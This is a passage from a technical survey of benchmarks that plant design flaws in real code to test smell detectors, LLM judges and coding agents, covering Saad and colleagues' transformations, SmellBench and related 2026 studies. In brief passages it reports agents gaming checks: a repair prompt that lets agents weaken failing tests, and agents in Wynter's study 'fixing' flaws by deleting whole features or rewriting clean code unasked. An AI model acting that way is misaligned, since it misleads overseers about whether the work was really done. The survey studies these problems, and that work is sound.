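| Real, filtered | 41 | 29 | 71% |

Real examples worked hardly better than planted ones until they were filtered, so accurate labels seem to matter at least as much as natural origins. Planted examples with the harmless moves removed might have closed much of the gap, but the experiment did not include this fourth set.

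The numbers are also small. If the two lists of reports were independent, a difference as large as the one between 25 out of 49 and 29 out of 41 would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time. The lists probably overlap, so this estimate is rough.

An example from Liu and colleagues makes the result easier to believe. In the scheduling program Quartz, a "factory" class creates objects and fills them with settings from "provider" classes. The older detector, trained on planted smells, reported one of the factory's methods because it used four of a provider's fields. The developers declined to move the method, since a factory is supposed to work that way. The planted training data contained four cases that taught the network to move methods from factories to providers, while the real data contained none, probably because developers rarely make that mistake.

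The other example is a method called `isEndOfFile` in a library for reading spreadsheet-like text files. It only compares a character with a constant from another class. Developers had moved similar methods in other projects, so the network trained on real examples recognised the pattern. The older detector missed it because random moves had not produced anything like it.

The older detector's precision on the five projects was also 51%. The gap between that and an AUC above 99% isn't all due to realism, because the two figures measure different things and come from different networks. Smells are rare in real code, and that alone can make precision low. The five projects have 11,772 methods. Suppose 40 of them have feature envy, and a detector catches all 40 but wrongly reports 1% of the rest. It would raise about 117 false alarms, and only a quarter of its reports would be right. A test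 set with equal numbers of smelly and clean samples hides this problem.

Svajlenko and Roy compared clone detectors' recall on planted clones with their recall on real ones from BigCloneBench, a benchmark they helped build that contains eight million clones from 25,000 Java systems. The two results were within 15 percentage points of each other in 19 of 27 cases. The largest gaps came from a difference in scoring. Four detectors that don't support Type 3 clones scored 0% on planted ones and 53% to 71% on real ones, because a clone counts as found on BigCloneBench if the detector finds 70% of it, even if it misses the altered line.

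This agreement covers only the easier clones. A single edit leaves two pieces of code almost identical, so Svajlenko and Roy compared their planted Type 3 clones with real ones that were at least 90% similar. Real copies can differ much more, and *Evaluating Clone Detection Tools* reports that detectors do worse on less similar clones. A high score on planted clones therefore doesn't show that a detector will find two copies of a pricing rule after several years of separate changes.

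### Smells that were there from the start

In *When and Why Your Code Starts to Smell Bad*, Tufano, Palomba and colleagues found that most of the smells they detected were already present when a developer first added the code to the project. They followed 200 Android, Apache and Eclipse projects through 579,671 commits, which are saved sets of changes, and after each commit ran a detector that applies fixed rules to code metrics. Smell-introducing refactoring instead implies that someone wrote a good design and someone else later made it worse.

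Commits don't show every change a developer made. If a class was tidy in its first week but got worse during a month of private work before it was committed, it will seem to have been badly written from the start. The study also covers only five smells, which include the Blob but not feature envy or long methods.

Still, if most Blobs never had a clean version, a planted one may differ from them in ways that a detector can learn. Merged classes tend to keep the separation that worried Naumovich and colleagues, while in a Blob written from scratch, any method can use any field. A detector trained on merged classes might learn to look for this separation, and would then miss Blobs that don't have it.

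Examples taken from project histories are biased too. Tufano and colleagues found that developers never removed 80% of smells, and that refactoring accounted for only 9% of the removals. Developers therefore deliberately repaired fewer than 2% of the smells. If feature envy is similar, the 14,209 real examples represent the few cases that a developer noticed and thought worth fixing. A detector trained on them learns what developers repair. That may be more useful than learning what breaks a textbook rule, but the examples aren't a representative sample of feature envy.

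### What a known original makes possible

A tester who plants a flaw knows exactly what changed, which is why the clone framework could expose CPD's trouble with numbers. CPD found 94% of Type 2 clones on BigCloneBench, so the problem wasn't apparent from its score. Real clones usually differ in several ways at once, so to find the problem there, a researcher would have had to read the missed clones and guess what they had in common.

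The tester also has the original for comparison. A natural Blob has no clean counterpart, so Politowski and colleagues had to write clean versions by hand. The original doesn't have to be good, because the variant only has to be worse than it. If the original has an awkward method elsewhere, both versions contain it, so it can't be the reason a judge prefers one of them. To train a detector on separate samples, however, researchers need to know that each "clean" method really is clean, and random sampling can't guarantee that.

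Training sets mostly don't keep each altered piece of code paired with its original. Hui Liu's team drew smelly and clean examples separately, and the rules for SACS can accept an altered method while sending its original to a reviewer, who may reject it. This is reasonable for training a detector, which has to judge one piece of code at a time, but a test of design judgement should keep each variant with its original.

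The tester would still have to check that each planted flaw is real. For feature envy, a simple check is whether the moved method uses its old class more often than its new one. `goods_total` would pass this check and `discounted` would fail. The failures are worth keeping as controls because they involve the same kind of edit without the envy. If a judge prefers the original just as strongly when `discounted` moves as when `goods_total` does, it is probably responding to a method in an unexpected place, and its preference is weak evidence that it can recognise feature envy.

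## Rule-based transformations for coupling and cohesion

Random moves produce doubtful labels because nobody checks whether a given move made the design worse. Saad and colleagues use stricter rules, under which each transformation applies only to code that already follows a design principle and changes it to break that principle. They used the transformed code to test whether language models can recognise tight coupling and low cohesion.

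Their code comes from 210 open-source Java projects, each with at least 1,000 stars and 1,000 commits, at most 150,000 lines, and some activity in the month of the study. They left out projects that didn't build. They made the changes with Spoon, a library for analysing and rewriting Java source code.

### Three ways to hard-code a dependency

Three of the four transformations undo dependency injection, as the tight-coupling operator did in the shop program. They apply only where every injected parameter has an abstract type, such as an interface. A Java interface lists the methods an object must have, so a parameter of that type accepts objects of any class that implements it. Each transformation picks one of those classes at random and hard-codes it.

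Here are the three forms in a Java version of the shop, assuming that the random choice falls on `StandardTax`:

```java
// original
class OrderService {
    private final Tax tax;
    OrderService(Tax tax) { this.tax = tax; }
}

// direct instantiation
class OrderService {
    private final Tax tax = new StandardTax();
    OrderService() {}
}

// unused injected dependency
class OrderService {
    private final Tax tax;
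    OrderService(Tax tax) { this.tax = new StandardTax(); }
}

// indirect instantiation
class OrderService {
    private final Tax tax;
    OrderService(Tax tax) { this.tax = StandardTax.createInstance(); }
}
class StandardTax implements Tax {
    static Tax createInstance() { return new StandardTax(); }
    // add as before
}
```

Direct instantiation is the most obvious form, because the parameter disappears and the service creates its own tax policy. The second form keeps the parameter but ignores it, so someone who reads only the constructor's first line would think the service still uses dependency injection. Indirect instantiation also moves `new` out of the service and into a factory method (a method that creates objects), but the service still depends on `StandardTax` by name.

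Before showing these classes to a model, Saad and colleagues removed the comments and the bodies of all methods except constructors. This kept the prompts short and removed any other coupling the method bodies might contain. It also made the flaw easier to find, since the planted line was a large part of what remained.

### A class filled with unrelated methods

The fourth transformation builds a class with low cohesion:

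1. Choose a target class that has at least three methods and scores 0 on YALCOM, a metric for lack of cohesion. Saad and colleagues treat such classes as highly cohesive.
2. Choose from one to nine source classes. Methods from different classes must not call each other or share fields.
3. Pick some methods at random from each source class, along with the fields they use.
4. Copy the target class and add these methods and fields to the copy.
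5. Give the copy a meaningless name, such as `GeneratedClass1a2b3c4d`.

The new name matters because `resetPassword` would look obviously out of place in a class called `PostageCalculator`. Even with the class renamed, a model could still use the method names to separate `postageFor` from `resetPassword`, without checking whether they share any data. Another rule excludes source and target classes that share an ancestor (other than Java's universal base class), because inherited behaviour could really connect their methods.

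The answer key groups the methods by the class they came from, which could occasionally be wrong. Suppose a source class has three methods, where the first shares a field with the second, and the second shares a different field with the third. If the transformation picks only the first and third, they share nothing in the new class, but the key still groups them together. A model that separated them would lose marks for a reasonable answer.

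### What the models had to do

Saad and colleagues tested three DeepSeek-R1 models, with roughly 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. These are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. The researchers left out closed models, such as OpenAI's, because companies change and withdraw them, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Each model did tasks with three levels of guidance:

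| Task | Coupling | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Say whether each listed pair of classes is tightly coupled | Say whether two methods serve the same responsibility |
| Guided generation | Given one class, list every class tightly coupled to it | Given one method, list the others that serve the same responsibility |
| Open-ended generation | Find all the tightly coupled pairs | Sort all the methods into groups by responsibility |

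The tests also varied in how much irrelevant code they included. For coupling, this code consisted of distractors, which are classes with no direct or indirect dependency on each other or on the altered classes. Distractors made up 10% to 90% of the classes in a prompt. Saad and colleagues deleted any statements in them that created objects, so that the only visible hard-coded dependencies were the planted ones. For cohesion, they varied the number of source classes from one to nine.

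They shuffled the classes and methods so that the order of the code would not affect the answers. They sorted the prompts into four groups by length and drew 100 from each combination of task, noise level and length. With three tasks and nine noise levels, this gave 10,800 prompts each for coupling and cohesion.

### How to read the scores

Most of the results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

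$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a prompt contains ten coupled pairs, and a model lists eight pairs, six of them correctly. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 is 0.67 out of a maximum of 1.

On a yes-or-no task, a model can get a fairly high F1 without any skill. If half the listed pairs are coupled, answering "yes" every time gives 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 0.67. Verification scores of 0.8 or 0.9 are therefore less impressive than they look.

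Sorting methods into groups needs a different measure, because a model might find the right groups but list them in another order. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at every pair of methods and checks whether the model and the answer key agree on keeping the two together or apart. If they agree on A of N pairs, and random groups of the same sizes would agree on E pairs on average, then:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{A - E}{N - E}$$

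An ARI of 1 means that the groups match the key exactly, and 0 means that they match no better than chance. In a small class, one misplaced method can lower the ARI a lot. For example, if a class has three postage methods and three password methods, and a model puts one of the postage methods in the password group, its groups match the key on ten of the 15 pairs of methods. Random groups of the same sizes would match on 7.6 pairs on average, so the ARI is (10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6), or 0.32.

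### Results for the largest model

With the least irrelevant code, the 70B model scored as follows:

| Task | Direct instantiation | Unused injected dependency | Indirect instantiation | Unrelated methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (F1) | 0.893 | 0.921 | 0.885 | 0.825 |
| Guided generation (F1) | 0.720 | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.649 |
| Open-ended generation | 0.601 (F1) | 0.609 (F1) | 0.624 (F1) | 0.433 (ARI) |

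Scores fell as the models got less guidance, but disguising the coupling made almost no difference. Saad and colleagues see this as a sign that the models have a general understanding of dependency. A simpler explanation is that the models may be matching class names across the prompt. In all three forms, the altered class refers to another concrete class by name, while the original refers only to an interface. Name matching would therefore work equally well on all three, and it requires no understanding of why the dependency is a problem.

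Larger models usually did better, which Saad and colleagues attribute to scale. Most of the gain came between 14B and 32B. On verification with direct instantiation, for example, the 14B, 32B and 70B models scored 0.796, 0.885 and 0.893. On the open-ended version of that task, the 32B model did better than the 70B one. The 70B model is built on Llama and the other two on Qwen, so size isn't the only difference between them.

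Distractors lowered scores most in the open-ended coupling task. As they rose from 10% to 90% of the classes, the 70B model's F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.27. (The scores in the table above average 0.61 at 10%, so the starting point is slightly uncertain.) The smaller models ended at 0.24 and 0.22. With one class given as a starting point, the 70B model stayed above 0.70 until the highest distractor levels, but the 32B model dropped from 0.72 to 0.35. Even on verification, scores began to fall once distractors exceeded about 60% of the classes.

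Cohesion scores were much steadier. The 70B model's F1 for verification was 0.825 with one source class and 0.827 with nine. In guided generation, the 32B model's score went from 0.597 to 0.596. Only the open-ended task got clearly harder: the 70B model's ARI fell from 0.44 with two source classes to 0.25 with nine.

The steady verification scores are not very surprising, because a model can decide whether two named methods belong together by looking only at those two, however many unrelated methods the class contains. To sort every method into groups, it has to consider the whole class.

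### Why the coupling score fell so far

Saad and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. In verification and guided generation, this reasoning typically mentioned more than 90% of the classes in the prompt. In the open-ended task with the most distractors, the 70B model's reasoning mentioned only about 61%. They conclude that the models stop checking systematically when there are too many possible pairs of classes (twenty classes, for instance, form 190 pairs).

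That may well be part of the reason, but skipping classes isn't necessarily a mistake when nine out of ten are distractors. A careful reader might silently dismiss a class that creates nothing. A better test would measure how often the reasoning left out a class that really was coupled.

The F1 score can also fall without any change in how well a model reads code. The prompts at each noise level cover the same range of lengths, so a higher share of distractors generally means fewer coupled pairs to find. Suppose there are 20 classes, and a model always finds two-thirds of the coupled pairs and wrongly reports 3% of the others. With 10% distractors, the other 18 classes might form nine coupled pairs. The model would find six of them and raise about five false alarms, for an F1 of 0.59. With 90% distractors, there might be only one coupled pair but about as many false alarms, and F1 over many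 such prompts would be 0.18.

These invented error rates show that the fall from 0.59 to 0.27 is weak evidence that distractors confused the models, though they don't show that the models' ability stayed the same. Separate figures for missed pairs and false alarms would help to settle the question.

The low scores are still a poor result, because a short script could probably solve the coupling task just by searching each class for the names of other concrete classes in the prompt. Saad and colleagues note that their method of generating examples left a simple pattern that the models didn't use. Because the task was a search problem, the scores don't show how well the models would judge two designs side by side.

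### Whether the altered code still behaves the same

Saad and colleagues argue that their examples are valid by construction. Dependency injection exists to loosen coupling, so replacing it with a hard-coded class must tighten it. Similarly, adding unrelated methods to a cohesive class must make it less cohesive. They discuss compilation and tests only briefly and don't report how many altered classes compiled or passed a test.

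The argument is convincing about the design rule, but it doesn't establish that behaviour stays the same. The main problem is that the transformation chooses a class at random. If the shop has both `StandardTax` and `NoTax`, the transformation will pick `NoTax` about half the time. The resulting code will be tightly coupled, as intended, but it will charge 3,600p for the order that should cost 4,320p.

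Choosing which implementation to hard-code is safest when an interface has only one, because the transformation can't pick the wrong one. Dependency injection is also least useful in that case, since the program has no alternative to switch to. Its main benefit there is to let tests supply a substitute, and some reviewers would call the hard-coded version simpler. The changes least likely to alter behaviour may therefore also be the ones that worsen the design least.

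Wrapper classes can cause another failure. Suppose `CachedTax` implements `Tax`, and its constructor takes another `Tax` object, which it uses to compute answers it hasn't cached. That parameter makes the constructor eligible for direct instantiation. If the transformation randomly chooses `CachedTax` as the class to instantiate, the code still compiles, but each new object creates another until the program crashes.

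Removing the constructor parameter also breaks any code that passes in a tax policy, as it broke `test_discount_alone`. If the class already has a constructor with no parameters, it ends up with two constructors that have the same signature, which Java doesn't allow. The other two forms avoid these errors by keeping the parameter, but a change in behaviour is then harder to notice.

The transformation for unrelated methods adds a new class that no other code uses, so the class has no earlier behaviour to preserve. It might not work if someone did use it, because the listed steps copy the fields that a method needs, but not the other methods it calls or the constructor code that sets those fields.

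A tester could turn this class into a degraded variant by making the program use it in place of the target class, but the added methods would be dead code, like the functions that the clone framework inserts. In a god class, other code relies on all of the class's responsibilities. To reproduce that, the tester would also have to redirect the source classes' callers to the new class and delete the old methods, as the obfuscation method for merging classes does.

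None of this affects the experiment much. The models saw the coupling examples without method bodies, nobody had to run the code, and the questions were only about structure. A service that creates the wrong tax policy is just as tightly coupled as one that creates the right one. A bug could distort the results, however, if someone reuses the transformations to make pairs for LLM judges or coding agents.

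For that purpose, the tester should hard-code a class only where every caller already passes it in, as in the shop program. This can be hard to confirm in Java, because many projects use a framework that creates the objects and connects them according to settings stored elsewhere.

A judge comparing pairs made this way might also prefer the original because it is familiar. Saad and colleagues generated new code partly to avoid testing models on examples from their training data, but the originals come from popular public projects, which the models may well have seen.

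### Newer models

The three models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Nobody seems to have published results from rerunning these tests on newer models.

The closest later study is *Beyond Strict Rules* (2026), which tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder on nine code smells in 30 real Java projects. The models did well on structurally simple smells such as Large Class and Long Method. A model can recognise those largely by size, so the result doesn't show whether it would notice a hard-coded dependency. *OODEval* (2026) found that 29 models had clear difficulty with the relationships between classes, but it tested them on producing designs rather than finding flaws in existing ones.

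As a next step, Saad and colleagues suggest asking models to repair the planted flaws. The original class would show one correct repair, though a model might find another that is just as good. Anyone who repeats the recognition tests should also run a script that searches for class names. If the script scores as well as a new model, the test is too easy to show that the model understands coupling.

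## SmellBench: a coding agent plants the flaws

Saad and colleagues had to program each transformation separately, and their rules worked only on Java classes with a suitable structure. In *SmellBench*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead described each flaw in English and left a coding agent to work out how to plant it. In each of the 294 tasks they built this way, another agent has to remove a planted flaw from a real Python project without changing what the code does.

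A second 2026 benchmark, by Dinu, Mihăescu and Rebedea, is also called SmellBench. In it, agents repair architectural smells that a tool has reported, some of which are false alarms, while Lin and colleagues plant the smells in theirs. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) describes both benchmarks.

### From a popular library to a planted smell

Lin and colleagues made the tasks in four steps:

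1. Choose seven repositories from the top-ranked Python packages. They are click, jinja, numpy, pandas, scikit-learn, seaborn and xarray.
2. Find places for each smell. A filter keeps source files of more than 500 lines. An agent picks the three to five most promising files by name, searches them, and returns five methods or classes where the smell would be easy to add. At most two may come from the same file, because an agent left to itself tends to settle on the files it opens first.
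3. Give an agent one of these places, a description of the smell and a difficulty level, and have it edit the code.
4. Run up to ten existing tests for each affected method. If any fail, the agent sees the error messages and tries to repair its work. Lin and colleagues drop the case if the tests fail again, or if no relevant tests exist.

For step 3, the main text's example of a strong enough agent is OpenHands, an open-source agent program, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to an appendix, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 made all the cases. The difference matters because SmellBench tests Sonnet 4.5 but not Opus 4.6.

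The average planted change covers 232 lines, 3.8 files and 4.3 methods, and has 23 tests. Making one takes about two million tokens, though most are cached text that costs little to reread.

SmellBench has 294 tasks, one for each combination of seven repositories, seven smells, three difficulty levels and two ways of wording the instructions. The planting agent writes both wordings for every smell it plants, so there may be only 147 different planted smells, each used twice, but Lin and colleagues don't say whether this is the case.

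### Describing a flaw in English

The seven smells are broader than the four flaws in the shop program. Some are named for the remedy, or for the principle that the code breaks.

| Name in SmellBench | The flaw | How it might look in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Envy | A method relies heavily on another class's data or behaviour | The service adds up the repository's rows |
| God Classes | A class has too many responsibilities | The service also handles stock and passwords |
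| Data Clumps | The same group of variables keeps appearing together | Every delivery function takes a street, a town and a postcode |
| Shotgun Surgery | One change requires edits in many scattered places | Six files each contain the discount threshold |
| Dead Code Elimination | Some code is unreachable, redundant or unused | A branch handles a kind of voucher that no longer exists |
| Interface Segregation | An interface forces its users to depend on methods they don't need | Every tax policy must also print invoices |
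| Deep Inlining | One method contains what used to be a chain of calls | `quote` includes the query, the discount and the tax |

Unlike a degradation operator, a smell specification describes only the finished flaw, and the agent has to find edits that produce it. The specification goes into the agent's prompt, along with a description of the difficulty level. For feature envy, the levels are:

- Easy: one method reaches directly into another class's data, and the change covers exactly two files.
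- Medium: the dependency passes through a chain of calls across three or more files and hides behind a wrapper. The agent mixes in legitimate helper methods to make the smell harder to see.
- Hard: the dependency looks intentional because it uses an advanced language feature, such as a decorator (a function that wraps another function). The change covers at least four files and includes at least one red herring.

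These levels control how well the agent hides the smell, not how much harm the smell does, so a hard case could be less harmful than an easy one. The camouflage also makes the medium and hard cases less like minimal pairs.

### Two planted smells in Click

In the easy dead-code case for Click, a library for building command-line programs, the agent added a function, `_check_command_alias_conflict`, with a branch that runs only if `resolved_name` has a value, which it never does. The medium case involves three files and the hard case four. The hard case also adds a decorator, `_command_resolver`, that makes the dead code harder to spot.

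In a feature-envy case, the smell is in the `parse_args` method of Click's `Command` class. Lin and colleagues also publish part of an analysis of a feature-envy case involving `Command`, without saying whether it is the same one. The first line of code below comes from that analysis, and the second is an invented sketch of how `Command` might use it:

```python
# parser.py: the planted line, in the parser
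self._last_state = state

# core.py: code in Command that now depends on it
state = parser._last_state
```

The parser's working data used to be private. Storing it in `_last_state` lets `Command` access it and do part of the parser's work. The stored data is valid only after parsing has finished, and nothing in the code enforces that order. This is a believable way to make a design worse, but it combines two flaws, misplaced logic and exposed internal data. An agent that moved the logic back but left `_last_state` in place would have fixed only the first.

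The task instructions come in two forms. A "guided" instruction names the smell and the file, and a "targeted" one also names the class or method. Both tell the agent what kind of flaw to look for, so SmellBench doesn't measure whether an agent would notice bad design without a hint.

### Whether the behaviour stayed the same

Lin and colleagues rely on existing tests to check behaviour, with an average of 23 tests for a change of 232 lines. Dristi and Dwyer found that existing tests missed about a fifth of faulty refactorings, so some versions with planted flaws probably contain hidden bugs too. Such bugs matter less here than in a side-by-side comparison, because the tested agents never see the original code.

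The prompt for repairing failed cases also creates a risk that an agent will make a case pass by weakening the test it failed. The prompt tells the agent to fix the tests, then to fix the code so that the tests pass, and it allows the agent to "adjust test-related code if needed". Lin and colleagues don't report how often agents edited tests. The stricter prompt in *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent plants bugs, forbids edits to tests unless the task explicitly allows them, and forbids any change to public or protected method signatures.

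The rule about signatures would be useful for SmellBench too, because its repositories are libraries and most of the code that calls them is elsewhere. If the planting agent added a parameter to a public pandas function and updated every call inside pandas, the project's tests could pass while other people's programs broke. Waseem and colleagues found that passing tests gave little assurance against this kind of break. They had language models refactor 150 Java files. Targeted tests gave a clear result for 65 of the refactored versions, and 60 passed. The researchers' screening classed 50 of those 60 as high-risk because they changed something that code elsewhere might depend on. The screening is very cautious, so many of the 50 may have been harmless.

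### What the agents achieved

Lin and colleagues tested six models in two agent programs, OpenHands and Qwen Code, with a 20-minute limit per task. They measured how often the repaired code passed the tests and how often the agent found the right class or method. A language model then scored each repair from 0 to 10 on code quality, structural soundness, smell elimination and coordination across files. The paper reports these scores divided by ten.

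| Model | Tests passed, OpenHands | Smell elimination, OpenHands | Tests passed, Qwen Code | Smell elimination, Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 0.48 | 94% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 93% | 0.42 | 92% | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 83% | 0.41 | 82% | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 0.37 | 86% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 80% | 0.30 | 78% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 0.23 | 66% | 0.23 |

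Nine of the twelve combinations passed the tests more than 80% of the time, but none scored much above 0.50 for removing the smell. Lin and colleagues conclude that tests alone can't distinguish good refactoring from bad. The way they built the tasks makes this almost inevitable, because every planted version had to pass its tests to get into the benchmark. An agent that changed nothing would therefore pass them all. The pass rate measures how often agents avoided breaking the code, not whether they improved it.

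The smell-elimination score is harder to interpret. In the judge's scoring guide, a 4 or 5 out of 10 means the agent fixed only the most obvious part of the smell. An average of 0.50 could mean this happened in most tasks, or that the agent fully repaired half the smells and left the rest alone. Lin and colleagues don't publish the spread of scores. The score for coordination across files adds little information, because both scores are higher when an agent leaves no unused helpers or imports behind. The two scores differ by at most 0.012 in all twelve combinations.

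Some scores are low because the model ran out of time. In an analysis of failures with OpenHands, Lin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 had a timeout rate of 77% because it spent too long reasoning.

All the models did well on Deep Inlining and badly on Shotgun Surgery. A planted Shotgun Surgery smell involves 5.7 files on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed only 2.7 when trying to repair one. This is the clearest sign in the results that agents stop too early, and it doesn't depend on the judge.

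One breakdown compares the two kinds of instruction. It appears to cover GPT-5-Mini with OpenHands, since its averages for tests and localisation match the row for that pair in the main results.

| Difficulty | Right place found, guided | Right place found, targeted | Average judge score, guided | Average judge score, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 67% | 92% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 65% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
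| Hard | 67% | 80% | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Naming the class or method helped the agent make better repairs in the easy and medium tasks. In the hard tasks, the agent found the right place more often, but its repairs were no better. Each figure covers only 49 tasks, so small differences mean little. Even so, knowing where a well-hidden smell is doesn't seem to be enough to remove it.

### The original code as the reference answer

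An agent planted each smell in existing code, so every task comes with a human-written answer, the original code. Lin and colleagues had the judge score that code as if it were an agent's repair. It scored 0.96 for code quality, 0.96 for structural soundness, 0.99 for coordination across files and 0.97 for smell elimination. They attribute the shortfall from 1 to the judge's tendency not to give full marks.

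These scores set a practical maximum, so an agent that scores 0.50 for smell elimination gets about 52% of the score for a complete repair. They also rule out uniformly harsh marking as the reason the best agents scored poorly.

They are weaker evidence that the judge can recognise good design, because the judge reads an analysis of the planted change together with the repair. A language model writes this analysis before the scoring, ranking each edit by how much it contributes to the smell and describing what would distinguish a thorough repair from a superficial one. When the "repair" is the original code, it exactly reverses the planted edits, so the judge can match it to the analysis edit by edit.

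A good repair that takes a different approach is a harder test for the judge. For example, an agent might keep the parser's stored state but add a proper method for reading the part that `Command` needs. The judge could accept this as a sound design or mark it down because `_last_state` is still there. Lin and colleagues don't report how the judge scores such repairs.

The scale also has no measured minimum, though submitting the planted versions unchanged would have been an easy way to find it. Under the scoring guide, an unchanged version should get 0 or 1 out of 10 for smell elimination. If the judge actually gave it 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average of 0.23 would mean almost no improvement.

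### What the agent's freedom gains and costs

Using an agent to plant flaws has two advantages over using fixed rules. It doesn't require a program-rewriting tool for each language, although all the cases so far are in Python. It can also produce flaws that involve several files and look different each time, such as a discount threshold scattered across a project, for which it would be hard to write a safe general rule.

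Nobody knows in advance what the agent will do, so each case needs checking afterwards. SmellBench checks that the tests pass, but offers little evidence that the planted version is worse. Lin and colleagues don't report any ratings by people or measurements by a static analyser, and the judge never scores the planted version. The model that analyses each change is told in its prompt that the change introduces a smell, so its account of the damage isn't independent. Calling the planted version worse therefore depends mainly on the agent having followed its instructions. For Shotgun Surgery, a tester could at least count the files that contain the scattered rule.

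Lin and colleagues also assume that the original is clean, but they acknowledge that some originals may already contain smells such as god classes. The preference for files of more than 500 lines makes this more likely. An existing smell can mislead an agent, because a guided instruction names only the smell and the file. If the file already had a god class, an agent that repaired it instead of the planted one would get no credit for finding the right place.

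The planted code may also look unnatural. *BugPilot* (2025) reports that agents told to insert bugs don't produce realistic ones. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) gives examples from an older dataset in which GPT-4 wrote comments pointing out the bug it had planted. Those findings concern bugs, and newer models are probably less clumsy. But Lin and colleagues admit that their planted smells resemble one another, which could let an agent learn what the planted smells have in common instead of the design principle.

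Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest smell-elimination score in both agent programs, and another Claude model planted the smells. A model may be better at undoing changes made by a related model, but Sonnet 4.5 may also just have been the best coder of the six. Having another company's model plant the smells in some of the cases would show whether the ranking changes.

Finally, Lin and colleagues ran each combination only once because of the cost. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about 0.35, an average over 294 tasks has a standard error of about 0.02. The gap between 0.50 and 0.48 for Sonnet 4.5 in the two agent programs could then easily be chance, but the gap between 0.50 and 0.23 could not.

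### Related benchmarks up to November 2026

All six models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. As of November 2026, nobody seems to have rerun SmellBench with newer models, but several studies from that autumn tested agents on similar work.

In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid artificial-looking flaws by taking code that developers had deleted and putting it back into the current version of a Python project. They then ask an agent to remove it. The average task involves 257 lines in 16 files. They keep a case only if the old code makes at least one previously passing test file fail. The cases are therefore not degraded variants, because the code's behavior changes, and an agent that does nothing fails every task. They need no judge, since they score agents by counting how many of the reinserted lines they delete and running the tests. GPT-6 Astra,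 the best of seven models, deleted 76% of the lines on average but got all the tests to pass in only 23% of the tasks. This suggests that cleaning up across many files is still hard for the strongest models, although the result is weak evidence of how they would do on SmellBench.

Yuan and colleagues also gave three models the same broken projects without asking them to remove old code, and the share of reinserted lines that the models deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, found a similar effect on 24,620 short programs. An agent with access to a static analyser's smell reports made more structural changes than one relying on its own judgement, and it produced successful refactorings 21 to 26 percentage points more often, though success was defined partly by a better score from the same analyser. Every SmellBench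 instruction names the smell, so the benchmark's scores may overstate how well agents would do without that help.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) plants violations of project rules, such as a data module that imports code from a web page's handler. Wynter also adds two safeguards that SmellBench lacks, running each combination five times and including five changes with no planted flaw as controls. When agents had to review these clean changes without outside help, they usually edited the code anyway. An agent that rewrites everything it sees will sometimes remove a planted smell by luck, and only clean controls can reveal this.

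Wynter also found that agents often removed a flaw by deleting the new file that contained it. Claude Fable 5.1, the largest model tested, removed the feature along with the flaw in 44 of its 125 unaided runs. Automatic checks written before each change was submitted detected whether the flaw was gone, and a separate rule checked for deleted files. Wynter's company sells the checking tool that the study evaluates, so the results on the tool's benefits call for caution. This conflict of interest is less of a concern for the deletions, which happened in runs that didn't use the tool.

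## Whole repositories made messier or cleaner

In SmellBench, the agent's task is to fix the bad design. More often, a programmer wants to add a feature, and the bad design makes that harder. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested whether messy code also makes it harder for coding agents. They built pairs of repositories that do the same job, one cleaner than the other, and gave an agent the same feature requests on both.

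Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which sells a static analyser called SonarQube, and they count code as cleaner when SonarQube reports fewer rule violations ("issues"). *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (Simoes and Venson, 2025) lists four qualities that SonarQube checks for: consistency, intentionality, adaptability and responsibility. An issue can therefore be anything from unconventional formatting to muddled logic.

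### One pipeline degrades and the other cleans

The degrading pipeline, Slopify, starts from a clean repository. It aims for code that a team might have written without code review or automatic checks, and avoids anything that looks like sabotage. A fresh agent carries out each phase:

1. **Build.** Get the repository compiling and its tests passing, and write down the commands that worked.
2. **Explore.** Go through the repository and write a summary in each directory worth degrading.
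3. **Transform.** Work through those directories, adding issues from a chosen set of SonarQube rules. Run the tests after each pass, and reject any pass that breaks them.

The agents inline helpers into their callers, copy logic into several places, add dead code and sometimes merge modules into one file. These are much the same operators as in the shop program, but an agent decides where to apply them.

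The cleaning pipeline, Vibeclean, starts from a repository with many issues. One agent gets it to build. Another goes through SonarQube's list of issues module by module, edits each flagged piece of code until the issue disappears, and runs the tests. It isn't allowed to redesign anything SonarQube doesn't flag. Strictly speaking, this pipeline doesn't make degraded variants, because the original is the worse version.

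Working in both directions helps separate the effect of messy code from the effect of machine editing. Agents might find code that another agent has edited harder to follow, whatever its quality. If every pair came from Slopify, the edited side would always be the messier one, and this difficulty would be mistaken for an effect of the mess. In a Vibeclean pair the edited side is the cleaner one, so the same difficulty would make clean code look worse. An effect that shows up in both kinds of pair is therefore more likely to come from the state of the code. Schmitt, Sarkar and Trivedi give this reason for the design in *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage*, on the company's blog.

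### Six pairs of two different kinds

Each cell in this table gives the cleaner side first. Cognitive complexity is a score that rises with branches and nesting.

| Repository | Pipeline | Lines of code (thousands) | Issues | Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
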